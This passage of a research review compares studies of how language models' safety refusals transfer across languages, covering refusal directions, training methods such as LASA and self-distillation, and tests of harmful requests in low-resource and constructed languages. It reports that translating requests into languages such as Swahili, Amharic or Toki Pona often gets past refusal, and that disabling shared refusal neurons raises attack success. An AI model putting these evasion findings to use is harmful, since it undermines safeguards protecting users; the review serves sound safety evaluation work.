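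The formula would select a layer even in a model that groups prompts by language throughout, so the shape of the two curves is better evidence than the fact that it finds a bottleneck. A different kind of measurement also supports the existence of a bottleneck. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) trained a simple classifier to identify a prompt's language from the hidden states of another multilingual model. The classifier's accuracy was 99.6% at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18, compared with 17% for guessing. The middle layers therefore retain some information about the language, but much less than the layers on either side.

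At layer 11 of the same model, the direction from harmless to harmful prompts in English had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the corresponding directions in Indic languages. The Indic directions had a cosine similarity of 0.95 with one another. This is direct evidence that the model represents harm in largely the same way across these languages, although the signal was stronger in English.

### A classifier trained on English, Chinese and Korean

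A layer that groups prompts by meaning may not distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. To test this, Yang and colleagues trained a small neural network to label a prompt as harmful or harmless from its hidden state at the bottleneck. They trained it on English, Chinese and Korean prompts, left the language model unchanged, and measured the classifier's accuracy in other languages, including Swahili. If the model represented harm separately in each language, a classifier trained without Swahili should do little better than guessing on Swahili prompts.

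The accuracy in Swahili depended on how well the language model knew Swahili. Yang and colleagues compared it with each model's score on a Swahili version of MMLU, the general knowledge test, and fitted the curve

safety accuracy = c · (1 − a · e^(−b · MMLU score))

where a, b and c are constants chosen to match the data. The curve rises quickly at first and then levels off near c. For the Qwen2.5 series it had an R² of 0.988, which means that it accounted for 98.8% of the variation in accuracy between models. Fits for Thai and for the Qwen3 series had an average R² of about 0.90.

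Yang and colleagues list only six models, all sizes of Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, so they probably fitted a curve with three adjustable constants to six points. Larger models in the same family also tend to be better at almost everything, and any two abilities that improve with size would give a smooth curve, whether or not one depends on the other. The curve levels off partly because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

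The results still agree with the pattern in the training experiments, where refusal carried over less well to languages a model knew poorly. Yang and colleagues then used the classifier's output in safety training.

### Weak links in four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) reached a much more negative conclusion in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They studied Hausa, Amharic, Swahili and Twi, a language of Ghana. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English questions and also wrote localised versions.

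The researchers computed an English refusal direction, r_en, as the difference between the average hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts. They computed a matching difference, r_L, for each African language, and then measured how much of the English direction was present in it:

retained component = 100 × (r_L · r_en) / (r_en · r_en)

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The measure equals the cosine multiplied by the ratio of the two lengths. A language scores 100% if its harmful prompts shift the hidden state as far along the English direction as English ones do, and scores below zero if they shift it the opposite way. The table gives the percentages at layer 16 for the directly translated prompts.

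| Language | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1 | −7.4 | −1.2 |
| Hausa | −0.6 | −1.6 | 1.0 |
| Swahili | −7.4 | 27.3 | −1.1 |
| Twi | 3.7 | 5.8 | 8.6 |

Eleven of the twelve results were below 10%, and six were negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, where the cosine with the English direction was 0.46, compared with between −0.15 and 0.14 in all the other cases. Localised prompts gave similar results.

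These numbers probably understate the connection, because the harmless prompts in the African languages did not come from the same dataset as the English ones. The harmless Twi prompts, for instance, came from a collection of parallel English and Twi sentences, so the contrast between harmful and harmless Twi prompts also includes other differences between them, such as topic or style. These could make r_L point away from the English direction even if the model represented harm identically in both languages.

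Applying the same procedure to a language such as Thai would have shown how large this effect is. Oppong and colleagues say that no suitable control language exists for models of this size, meaning a moderately resourced language in which safety training works. Thai comes close, since Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B complied with only 10% of harmful requests in Thai.

Within each African language, the directions for translated and localised prompts were almost identical, with cosine similarities of 0.95 or more. Oppong and colleagues take this to mean that the models understand both versions but do not connect them to refusal. However, they computed both directions by subtracting the same average of harmless prompts, which by itself makes the directions more alike.

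The researchers also estimated how likely the models were to begin an answer with a standard refusal. The average was about 1%, but this measure misses refusals that are worded differently or written in an unexpected language. Hausa had the highest figure, 3.6%, even though its link to the English direction was very weak. The Swahili result for Llama is better supported, because native speakers who read the answers also judged Llama comparatively good at refusing in Swahili.

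### Four results from one model

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, computed a single direction from harmful and harmless prompts in ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in other languages. The three models they tested refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones, but the scores still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the low-resource languages.

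Aziz and colleagues report this as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, replied that the harmless prompts had been too easy to distinguish from harmful ones. They trained a classifier on English hidden states and tested it in nine languages with two sets of prompts. The harmless prompts in the easy set were ordinary instructions. Those in the hard set, which came from XSTest, were worded like harmful requests, as was the earlier question about how to kill a Python process.

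All three teams tested Qwen2.5-7B in Swahili and Amharic, so their results can go side by side.

| Study | Layer | Harmless prompts | Measure | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aziz and colleagues | 15 | Same set in every language | AUC | far above 0.5 | far above 0.5 |
| Balani and Panda, easy | 13 | Ordinary instructions | AUC | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Balani and Panda, hard | 23 | Worded like harmful requests | AUC | 0.79 | 0.56 |
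| Oppong and colleagues | 16 | Different sets for English and the African languages | Cosine with English | −0.02 | −0.04 |

A low cosine and a high AUC are compatible. Suppose that harmful and harmless Swahili prompts are 10 units apart on average, but only 1 of those units lies along the English direction. The cosine is then 0.1. If single prompts vary along that direction with a standard deviation of 0.3, and their scores follow a normal distribution, the AUC is

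AUC = Φ(1 / (0.3 × √2)) ≈ 0.99

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A classifier could therefore tell the prompts apart almost perfectly, even though most of the difference between them has nothing to do with the English direction.

This does not fully reconcile the results, because the cosines for Qwen are slightly negative. A negative cosine means that the average harmful prompt scores lower than the average harmless one, which would normally put the AUC below 0.5. Aziz and colleagues found an AUC far above 0.5 in the same model, only one layer away. The discrepancy most likely comes from the choice of harmless prompts, since Aziz and colleagues used translations of the same set in every language.

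The choice of harmless prompts also limits what Aziz and colleagues can conclude. When Balani and Panda switched to the hard set, the AUC fell by less than 0.01 in French but almost to chance in Amharic. The classifier had probably relied partly on topic or style, which are preserved better in translation than the distinction between a harmful request and a harmless one with similar wording. In Swahili and Telugu the AUC was still about 0.79, so some information about harm remains.

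The choice of layer may explain part of the drop. Balani and Panda used the layer where the classifier worked best in English, which was layer 23 for the hard set. This layer comes after the shared-meaning layer that Yang and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B, so the prompts' representations may already have been separating by language again. But the drop was about as large in a second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, at layer 20 of 32, well within the middle range.

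Translation quality is another possible cause, because a small translation model produced all the prompts. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored about the same, but the AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu and by only 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese. How the model splits words may also matter, since Qwen uses about eight tokens per English word in Telugu and about one in Mandarin. With only nine languages, the researchers could not separate this from the effect of limited training text.

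### What happens when researchers change the hidden states

A classifier can find information in a model's hidden states that the model never uses, so intervening on those states is a better test of what causes refusal. Several of these teams did so.

Aziz and colleagues found that harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on the shared direction and therefore often fell below the range where the model refuses. If the lower scores cause the failures to refuse, adding more of the direction should restore refusal. Adding it often did, though low-resource languages needed a larger amount than high-resource ones, and the model still did not refuse some harmful requests.

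The researchers then built a classifier to identify harmful prompts, and added the direction only for those prompts and removed it for the rest. They set the classifier's threshold using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language. With this intervention, the refusal rate was 54.5 percentage points higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones, compared with about 34 points higher without it. This means that some of these models' failures occur because the signal is present but too weak to trigger refusal.

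Restoring refusal by adding a direction is not strong evidence that languages share a representation of harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in English, including refusals of crimes and of questions too vague to answer. The cosine similarity between directions was typically only 0.4 to 0.6, yet adding any of them made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Removing a direction was more selective. Without the safety direction, safety refusals largely disappeared, but the model still refused about 30–50% of the requests that were vague or beyond its abilities.

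Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, identified chains of individual neurons that were active during refusals in English and looked for the same chains in nine other languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Nepali. They then fixed the shared neurons at their average values for harmless prompts. In Qwen3-8B, the attack success rate (ASR) across the other languages rose from 33% to 92% on one set of harmful requests and from 44% to 79% on another. In Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 21 and 10 percentage points. Doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen chains changed the rates by less than 3 points.

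This is good evidence that the models use some of the same mechanisms to refuse in English and in the other languages. But Miao and colleagues chose the neurons by how much they contributed to writing refusals, so the result is weaker evidence about how the models detect harm. The difference may be important because in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, the direction for harm in the middle layers was nearly perpendicular to the change that accompanied refusal, and the effect of adding the harm direction at layer 10 disappeared before it reached the output.

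*Minionese* (2026), a study of three models, divides failures into those where the harm signal is too weak, those where the signal is present but does not trigger refusal, and mixtures of the two. The results for Qwen2.5-7B suggest that a weak harm signal is more of a problem in Amharic than in Swahili. The evidence for Twi and Hausa is only correlational, since none of these interventions included them.

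## Training experiments that act on representations shared between languages

If a model's middle layers process a Swahili request much as they process the same request in English, safety training that uses those layers should carry over to other languages better than training on text alone. Several teams have built training methods on this idea. A fair test is to train one model with such a method and another with ordinary safety training, both on the same few languages, and then compare them in languages left out of the training.

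### LASA: a harm classifier in the middle layers

Yang and colleagues' method, Language-Agnostic Semantic Alignment (LASA), first locates the layer where prompts group most clearly by meaning rather than by language.

Next, the researchers train the small harm classifier described earlier, which reads the hidden states at that layer. For each request the classifier produces a number z, and the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns it into a probability that the request is harmful. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

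L = −[s · log σ(z) + (1 − s) · log(1 − σ(z))]

where s is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. If the classifier gives a harmful request z = 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it gives the same request z = −2, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13, so confident mistakes cost the most.

Finally, the researchers train the language model to answer in light of the classifier's output. They use a version of KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), a form of preference training in which each answer has its own label, "desirable" or "undesirable", and needs no paired alternative. The loss is the average over the training answers of

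ω(w) · σ(λ · (log [P(y | x, z) / P_ref(y | x, z)] − k))

Here x is the request, y is the answer, w is its label and z is the classifier's output. P is the probability the model gives the answer, and P_ref is that probability before this stage. Their ratio shows how much more likely the answer has become. The constant k allows for how far the model has drifted overall, and λ sets the scale. The weight ω depends on the label. It has to be negative for desirable answers, so that training makes them more likely, and positive for undesirable ones, so that training makes them less likely.

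The model receives z as a sentence, although the formula makes it look like a number. If the classifier labels a request harmful, the program inserts a short English note before the answer, telling the model that the request is harmful and that it should refuse in the user's language. Otherwise, the model answers as usual.

LASA therefore still works as a classifier after training. When a LASA model refuses a Swahili request, the classifier may have detected the harm and the model may only have followed an English instruction. That is still transfer, because the classifier's training data included no Swahili, but it does not show that the model itself has learned to refuse in Swahili.

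### The comparison with ordinary training in three languages

Yang and colleagues compared LASA with six other methods: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimisation (DPO), KTO without the classifier, and three other kinds of preference training called ORPO, CPO and MPO. MPO is a multilingual safety method meant to give a model the same preference for safe answers in other languages that it shows in its strongest one. The researchers trained all the models on English, Chinese and Korean, then tested them in those languages and in seven held-out ones: Arabic, Bengali, Italian, Javanese, Swahili, Thai and Vietnamese.

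The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent on MultiJail. The averages cover all ten languages.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, Swahili | Qwen, Bengali | Qwen, average | Llama-3.1-8B, Swahili | Llama, Bengali | Llama, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 27 | 12.5 | 46 | 39 | 21.0 |
| SFT | 51 | 13 | 7.4 | 38 | 16 | 7.3 |
| DPO | 47 | 15 | 8.2 | 29 | 16 | 9.3 |
| KTO | 57 | 11 | 7.8 | 19 | 9 | 3.4 |
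| ORPO | 45 | 12 | 6.4 | 28 | 13 | 5.1 |
| CPO | 44 | 19 | 9.0 | 32 | 17 | 7.3 |
| MPO | 46 | 16 | 8.1 | 28 | 14 | 5.3 |
| LASA | 13 | 5 | 2.5 | 8 | 5 | 1.7 |

In Qwen, the six other methods barely improved refusal in Swahili, while LASA cut the attack success rate from 56% to 13%. The rates are nearly all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 prompts per language, but LASA's lead of at least 31 points over the other methods is far too large to be chance. In Llama, ordinary training carried over to Swahili much better. KTO alone lowered the rate from 46% to 19%, which left less room for LASA to improve on it. The paper also reports a second, lower set of results for DPO on Llama, with 19% in Swahili, and does not explain the difference.

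Ordinary training did carry over to the other five held-out languages. In Llama, the average ASR for Arabic, Italian, Javanese, Thai and Vietnamese was 12.4% before training and between 0.6% and 5.4% after it, depending on the method. Qwen's rates in these languages were already 8% or less before training, so they had little room to fall. Training on three languages was enough for most of the held-out languages, but it failed mainly in Swahili and, to a lesser extent, Bengali.

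On translated HarmBench requests, Qwen's rate in Swahili was 86% before training, 56–79% after the ordinary methods and 25% after LASA. In Bengali, however, LASA's 16% was no better than SFT's 16% or ORPO's 14%.

LASA differs from ORPO in both its classifier and its training method, because its last stage uses KTO. The researchers also ran LASA with SFT and with ORPO in that stage, so each of these two methods can be compared with and without the classifier. The table gives the ASR averaged over MultiJail and HarmBench.

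| Model and training method | Swahili, without classifier | Swahili, with classifier | Bengali, without classifier | Bengali, with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, KTO | 65.0 | 19.0 | 19.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 59.0 | 15.5 | 14.5 | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ORPO | 50.5 | 28.5 | 13.0 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KTO | 22.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 41.5 | 19.0 | 22.5 | 11.5 |
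| Llama-3.1-8B, ORPO | 25.5 | 18.5 | 14.0 | 6.5 |

The classifier lowered the rate in all twelve comparisons, though by only one point for Llama with KTO in Bengali. This is strong evidence that the classifier helps regardless of the training method.

Llama's ASR rose when Yang and colleagues moved the classifier towards the first or last layer. With the classifier at the last layer, the ASR averaged 8.0% over both test sets, compared with 2.8% at the chosen layer and 4.4% for KTO with no classifier. For the harm classifier to help, it therefore has to be at a layer where Swahili and English prompts with the same meaning have similar representations.

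### What the LASA experiment leaves open

Yang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. They tested general knowledge, mathematics and conversation, where average scores held steady or rose slightly, but few questions in such tests resemble harmful requests. If the classifier labels a harmless Swahili question as harmful, the model receives an inserted note instructing it to refuse. An ASR of 13% does not measure how often this happens.

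The LASA experiments also did not test the classifier and the inserted note without the last training stage. A model that already follows English instructions might refuse most of the flagged requests with no further training. If so, LASA's benefit would come almost entirely from detecting harm, and a developer could get that benefit by placing a filter in front of the model.

The judge model, GPT-4o, labelled each answer "safe" or "unsafe", and its instructions defined any answer without unsafe content as safe, so a confused reply in Swahili would usually count as safe. As evidence that the models understood the requests, the researchers cite the models' average score on a translated knowledge test in Swahili, Bengali and Javanese, which was about 43% for Qwen and 44% for Llama. Guessing would give 25%, so the models had some ability, but the average does not show how well they understood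 Swahili.

In a check of 200 answers from Llama, the judge was correct 80% of the time in Swahili and at least 95% of the time in the other languages. The Swahili figure is very rough because the check covered only about 20 answers per language. Errors of that size could change the 13% figure considerably, but they are unlikely to explain the fall from 56%.

Another test replaced some words in the prompts with emojis. When the emojis stood for words almost one for one, LASA and ORPO both had an ASR of 3%. When the model had to work out the meaning in several steps, the ASR was 11% for LASA and 4% for ORPO. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, since their classifier can detect only harm that is already clear at the layer it takes as input. This limitation could also apply to any language that a model has to decode while processing the prompt.

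### Teaching a model with its own English reasoning

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (MSD) uses self-distillation. In distillation, one model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). In self-distillation, both are copies of the same model, and the teacher gets extra information.

If a request is in Bengali, for example, the student receives only the Bengali text. The teacher also receives an English translation and an instruction to reason in English and then answer in Bengali. The model refuses more reliably when it has the English version, so the teacher's answers are safer. In Llama-3-8B, the average attack success rate (ASR) on MultiJail was 21.2% for the ordinary model and 3.8% for the same model as teacher. Training then adjusts the student until it gives similar answers without the English text.

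This training requires translated requests but no written refusals in any language. The researchers used XSafety requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and held out Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Thai, Swahili and Javanese.

At each position t in an answer, both copies give a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average over positions of

w_t · KL(p_student ‖ p_teacher)

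where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they are identical. Before a final rescaling, the weight is

w_t = c_t · (1 − q_t)

Here c_t is the teacher's certainty, from 0 to 1, and q_t is the probability the student gives the teacher's first choice. If the teacher is nearly certain that the next word begins a refusal (c = 0.9) and the student gives that word a probability of 0.1, the weight is 0.81. If the student already gives it 0.95, the weight is 0.045. Training therefore concentrates on the words where the student differs from a nearly certain teacher. The weighting helped, but most of the benefit remained without it. In Llama-3-8B, the average ASR after training was 3.3% with equal weights and 2.0% with the weights above.

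The student learned either from its own answers or from the teacher's. The table shows Llama-3-8B results for the first version, which usually worked better. The last column is the model's Swahili score on MMMLU, a multilingual version of the MMLU knowledge test.

| Training | Swahili ASR | Javanese ASR | MMMLU in Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5 | 39.4 | 36.4 |
| SFT | 50.8 | 6.4 | 13.7 |
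| DPO | 53.3 | 6.7 | 17.4 |
| ORPO | 77.5 | 1.3 | 12.8 |
| MPO | 14.9 | 22.2 | 35.9 |
| Self-distillation | 4.1 | 5.1 | 36.3 |

Self-distillation worked very well in Swahili, but comparing it with SFT, DPO and ORPO is not entirely fair. Models trained with those three methods scored well below the roughly 25% expected from guessing on MMMLU's four-option questions. The training had apparently damaged their Swahili so badly that they often gave no valid answer. The study counts invalid (unnatural or irrelevant) answers as successful attacks, so some of DPO's 53.3% ASR may be nonsense rather than harmful help. MPO is a fairer comparison because it preserved the model's Swahili, and self-distillation still had a much lower ASR than MPO in both held-out languages.

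The same scoring rule probably explains a disagreement with the LASA experiment. On MultiJail in Swahili, untrained Qwen2.5-7B has an ASR of 99% in one study and 56% in the other. Both figures could be right if about half of the model's Swahili answers contained harmful help and nearly all the rest were confused.

For the models trained by self-distillation, the paper reports invalid and harmful answers separately. Qwen2.5-7B's failure rate in Swahili fell to 33.3%, with 27.6% of answers invalid and 5.7% harmful. Qwen3-8B's rate fell only from 94.9% to 67.6%, but just 6.7% of its answers were harmful, while 61.0% were invalid. In a published example, Qwen3-8B correctly reasons in English that a request involves prostitution and may be illegal, then writes incoherent Swahili. The paper does not give the same breakdown for the untrained models or the other methods, so it is unclear how much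 of the improvement came from fewer harmful answers rather than fewer invalid ones.

The researchers also measured the distance between student and teacher before and after training. It shrank almost as much in the held-out languages as in the training languages. For Llama-3-8B, the reduction was 30% in the held-out languages and 34% in the training languages, and for Qwen3-8B it was 33% and 39%.

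Each pass through the data takes longer with self-distillation than with DPO because the model has to generate answers during training. But after 30 minutes of training on one processor, Llama-3-8B's average ASR was 2.7% with self-distillation and 11.1% with DPO.

The study has the same gap as LASA on over-refusal. It says an evaluation on harmless requests addresses this concern, but gives no refusal rates for them. The training requests came from a set of safety tests, so the student could have learned to refuse more often in general. Training left Llama-3-8B's average score on MMMLU, a test of general ability, unchanged at 48.2%. The score fell to 18.6% in a variant where the teacher saw a ready-made refusal instead of the English request, so the effect on general ability depends on what extra information the teacher is given.

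### Training only the neurons that languages share

Miao and colleagues fine-tuned the model on harmful requests and refusals in English and in translation, but changed only the weights attached to the English chains of neurons that they had linked to refusal. These weights make up 0.5–0.7% of the model.

They give a mathematical argument for why this should help another language L. Let g_EN and g_L be the gradients of the safety loss in English and in L for the neurons that both languages use. A gradient shows how the loss changes as each weight changes. For a small training step of size η, the loss in L changes by about

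−η · (g_L · g_EN + α · g_L · g_L)

where the dots between gradients are dot products and α is the weight given to training data in L. The second term always lowers the loss when α is above zero. If the researchers leave L out, that term disappears, and English data helps only if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. Using the same neurons is therefore not enough for transfer.

Miao and colleagues measured how harmful prompts shift the activity of each shared neuron. Prompts in English and the other languages shifted these neurons in similar directions, more so than they did randomly chosen neurons. Languages with more text in pretraining tended to match English more closely. This supports the argument, but the study did not compare gradients directly, and activity is a different quantity.

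The transfer experiment trained Gemma-2-9B on all the languages except one, then tested it in the missing language. It repeated this for five languages. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on MultiJail, in percent.

| Held-out language | Before training | After training on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 13.0 | 7.3 |
| Korean | 10.2 | 1.9 |
| Afrikaans | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Hungarian | 9.2 | 4.4 |
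| Nepali | 13.7 | 2.9 |

The rate fell in every language, including Korean and Hungarian, which have no close relative among the other training languages. Bengali had the smallest proportional improvement except for Afrikaans, which had little room to improve. But the paper's main comparison lists rates of 20.3% in Bengali and 14.6% in Korean for the untrained model on the same test set. The exact figures are not reliable, because a seven-point difference for an unchanged model is larger than the measured improvement in Bengali.

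A more serious limitation is that Miao and colleagues did not run ordinary fine-tuning with a language left out. Their result shows that refusal carried over to the omitted language, but not that restricting training to the shared neurons caused this. The choice of neurons did matter when no language was left out. In Gemma, training the refusal neurons lowered the average MultiJail rate from 10.9% to 2.5%, while training an equal number of randomly chosen neurons lowered it only to 9.6%. LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, also reached 2.5%. In Llama-3.1-8B, training random neurons gave most of the benefit, cutting the rate from 31.9% to 9.0%, compared with 5.0% for the refusal neurons.

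The researchers also tried training on English alone. In Gemma, this produced most of the improvement. The average MultiJail rate over five languages fell from 12.3% to 3.9% with English alone, and to 2.3% when the other languages were added. In Qwen3-8B, the rate was 23.4% after English-only training and 8.3% after training in all the languages. The paper gives Qwen's untrained rate as 15.2% in one table and 28.1% in another, perhaps because of swapped columns, so it is unclear whether English-only training helped.

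Unlike the other two studies, this one reports over-refusal. On XSTest, the refusal rate for harmless requests fell from 0.8% to 0.4% in Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen3-8B. Gemma and Llama therefore became safer without refusing more of these requests. The study does not break the rates down by language, so over-refusal could still have increased outside English, where almost all of the increase from MSafeTemp training in Olmo occurred.

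### Changing a model without further training

Some methods change a model directly instead of training it on more examples. The self-distillation study tested one that steers the hidden states along the refusal direction described by Wang and colleagues. Steering did not help, and the average MultiJail rate rose slightly, from 21.7% to 23.5% in Qwen3-8B and from 21.2% to 22.4% in Llama-3-8B. Wang and colleagues had reduced compliance to almost zero in most languages by adding such a direction, so the effect probably depends a good deal on where and how strongly researchers add it.

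Sparse weight editing, which Liang and colleagues proposed in 2026, changes a small number of the model's weights. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* groups it with methods that need little data but may work less well on new test sets and reduce the model's general ability. The paper did not test sparse weight editing, so it doesn't show whether the method has these problems.

Layer swapping combines layers from two models into one. A developer could take the middle layers from a model with good safety training in English and the outer layers from a version that is better at the target language. If the middle layers represent meaning in much the same way for both languages, the combined model might refuse harmful requests in the target language without any safety training data in that language. LASA depends on the same assumption, but none of the three studies above compares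 its method with layer swapping.

### Three training languages or 44

The LASA experiment seems to conflict with the MSafeTemp experiment by Neuwinger and colleagues, in which ordinary SFT and DPO on 44 languages carried over well to 16 others. One explanation is that a model learns to refuse across languages only after safety training in many of them, but the experiments also differ in other ways.

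Both teams trained Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on HarmBench requests, so their results are the most comparable ones available. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR), in percent, over each experiment's held-out languages, and the result of self-distillation on MultiJail.

| Training | Training languages | Model and test | Held-out languages, before | Held-out languages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
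| SFT | 3 | Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | 29.9 | 12.7 |
| DPO | 3 | Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | 29.9 | 14.7 |
| ORPO | 3 | Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | 29.9 | 5.7 |
| LASA | 3 | Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | 29.9 | 5.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 44 | Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | 16.0 | 2.1 |
| Self-distillation | 4 | Llama-3-8B, MultiJail | 28.9 | 2.5 |

In relative terms, training on 44 languages cut the rate by 87%, while training on three languages cut it by 81% with ORPO, 57% with SFT and 51% with DPO. The gap between three and 44 languages is therefore much smaller with ORPO than with DPO, so the training method explains part of it. With self-distillation, four languages were enough for broad transfer in at least one model.

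No experiment has isolated the effect of the number of training languages. Yang and colleagues trained on at most three languages, and Neuwinger and colleagues on at least 44. Miao and colleagues come closer with their English-only runs, but their larger training set includes the test languages, so the comparison measures direct training as well as transfer.

LASA and MSafeTemp also held out different languages. Swahili and Bengali, where the methods compared with LASA did worst, were among MSafeTemp's 44 training languages. MSafeTemp's hardest cases look similar, since Apertus-8B improved little in Zulu even though the training data included Swahili, a related language.

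The effect of the base model is better established, because Yang and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama on the same data and tested them the same way. KTO lowered the Swahili rate by 27 points in Llama but did not lower it in Qwen. Neuwinger and colleagues did not train a Qwen model on MSafeTemp, so nobody knows whether training on 44 languages would have solved the hardest case in the LASA experiment.

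Yang and colleagues also ran every trained model on two test sets, so differences between a model's two results come from the requests. After CPO, Qwen's rate in Swahili was 44% on MultiJail and 79% on HarmBench. Swahili was still Qwen's worst language on both sets after every kind of training.

The self-distillation study isolated the effect of the judge by having three judge models score the same answers. For Llama-3-8B on translated requests from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, self-distillation did clearly better than rDPO, a version of DPO that tolerates mislabelled pairs, when GPT-4o was the judge (1.8% against 6.4%, where lower is better). With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the rates were 1.7% for self-distillation and 1.4% for rDPO. Self-distillation greatly improved on the untrained models under all three judges, so the choice of judge matters most when comparing methods with low rates.

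Differences between studies can be much larger. On MultiJail in nine languages other than English, the untrained Llama-3.1-8B averaged 3.3% in Neuwinger and colleagues' test and 21.9% in Yang and colleagues' test. Differences in judges, generation settings or prompt selection could explain the gap. Because the untrained model's rate differs more than sixfold, the 2.1% after training on 44 languages and the 5.7% after ORPO on three cannot show which approach is safer.

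A direct test would train the same model in separate runs on 3, 12 and 44 languages, with the same total number of examples in each run. It would hold out the same languages from every run and use one judge that distinguishes harmful answers from confused ones. It would also need harmless requests in the held-out languages to measure over-refusal.

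## Tests in Esperanto and Toki Pona

The training experiments used natural languages. Researchers have also tested refusal in Esperanto and Toki Pona, two constructed languages that developers are unlikely to use much in safety training. Models understand Esperanto far better than Toki Pona, so comparing the two helps show how understanding affects refusal.

### Two very different languages

L. L. Zamenhof published Esperanto in 1887 as a second language for international use, and drew most of its vocabulary from Romance and Germanic languages. Estimates of the number of speakers range from about 30,000 to 2 million. The Esperanto Wikipedia has about 390,000 articles, so models probably see a good deal of Esperanto in pretraining.

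Sonja Lang, a Canadian translator, put a first version of Toki Pona online in 2001 and published a full description in 2014. Probably no more than a few thousand people use the language. It has only about 130 words, which speakers combine to express anything more specific. *Jan pona*, literally "good person", can mean a friend, and *telo nasa*, "strange liquid", can mean alcohol. Words don't change form to show plural or tense.

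Toki Pona has only about ten syntax rules, according to *Basic concepts and tools for the Toki Pona minimal and constructed language* (Fabbri, 2018), but its sentences are often ambiguous. Fabbri gives four main reasons: the small vocabulary, prepositions that can also act as nouns or verbs, the lack of a marker before the verb when the subject is "I" or "you", and incomplete sentences.

This ambiguity matters in a safety test because a harmful request in English usually names a particular drug, weapon or crime, and Toki Pona has no word for most of these. A translator has to describe them instead, and the description may also fit something harmless.

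### How well models translate them

In *ConlangBench*, Jeong, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on translation between English and 21 constructed languages. They found nearly 21 million matching Esperanto-English sentence pairs, but only about 75,000 for Toki Pona and English. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of letters and words it shared with a reference translation.

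Qwen3.5-9B, a mid-sized open model, was also trained on eight of the languages separately. The table shows its scores before and after training on about a million tokens, with Klingon, the language invented for *Star Trek*, for comparison.

| Language | Into English, before | Into English, after | From English, before | From English, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esperanto | 60.5 | 63.0 | 49.5 | 54.3 |
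| Toki Pona | 23.2 | 41.1 | 13.3 | 59.6 |
| Klingon | 9.7 | 55.4 | 7.9 | 56.5 |

After training, the model scored lower when translating Toki Pona into English than when translating any of the other seven languages. It did better on Klingon, even though its Klingon score before training was lower than its Toki Pona score and the collection has fewer Klingon sentences. A shortage of text therefore cannot be the only reason Toki Pona is hard to translate into English.

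Two large commercial models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, also did worse at translating Toki Pona into English than at writing it, with average scores of 34.5 and 52.1 and no extra training. Models usually did better at translating a constructed language into English than at writing it. Jeong and colleagues attribute the reversal to Toki Pona's ambiguity.

The scoring method probably understates how well models understand Toki Pona. One test sentence, "My hovercraft is full of eels", has a Toki Pona version that literally means "many rope fish are in my water-moving house". A model that translated this as "There are lots of eels in my boat" would have understood it well, but its translation would score low because it shares few words with the reference. The scores are therefore a rough guide to understanding. The tests included no harmful requests.

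### The understanding rate

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Outcome, Different Evidence*, tested refusal in Esperanto and Toki Pona. They adapted 105 harmful tasks from HarmBench and two similar collections, and sent them to six models between February and May 2026. They left out tasks that were not clearly harmful or that depended on technical terms or specialised names, so the remaining tasks are probably easier to express in Toki Pona than harmful requests in general.

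A researcher with more than a year's experience of Toki Pona led the translation, and the others had at least a month of training. Two researchers drafted or adapted each translation independently and settled their differences by discussion. They could make a request vaguer than the original, but could not change the task or add new steps.

For each model and language, Jiang and colleagues report an understanding rate (UR) alongside the ASR:

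UR = P(the model identifies the task and treats it as the task to answer)

A judge model, Mistral Large, labelled the responses. A refusal that names the task counts as understanding the request, and so does a safe alternative to what the user wanted. Even an accurate English translation of the request does not count, because the model has treated the request as a language exercise.

The table gives UR followed by ASR, in percent. The cipher replaces each letter of an English request with another letter.

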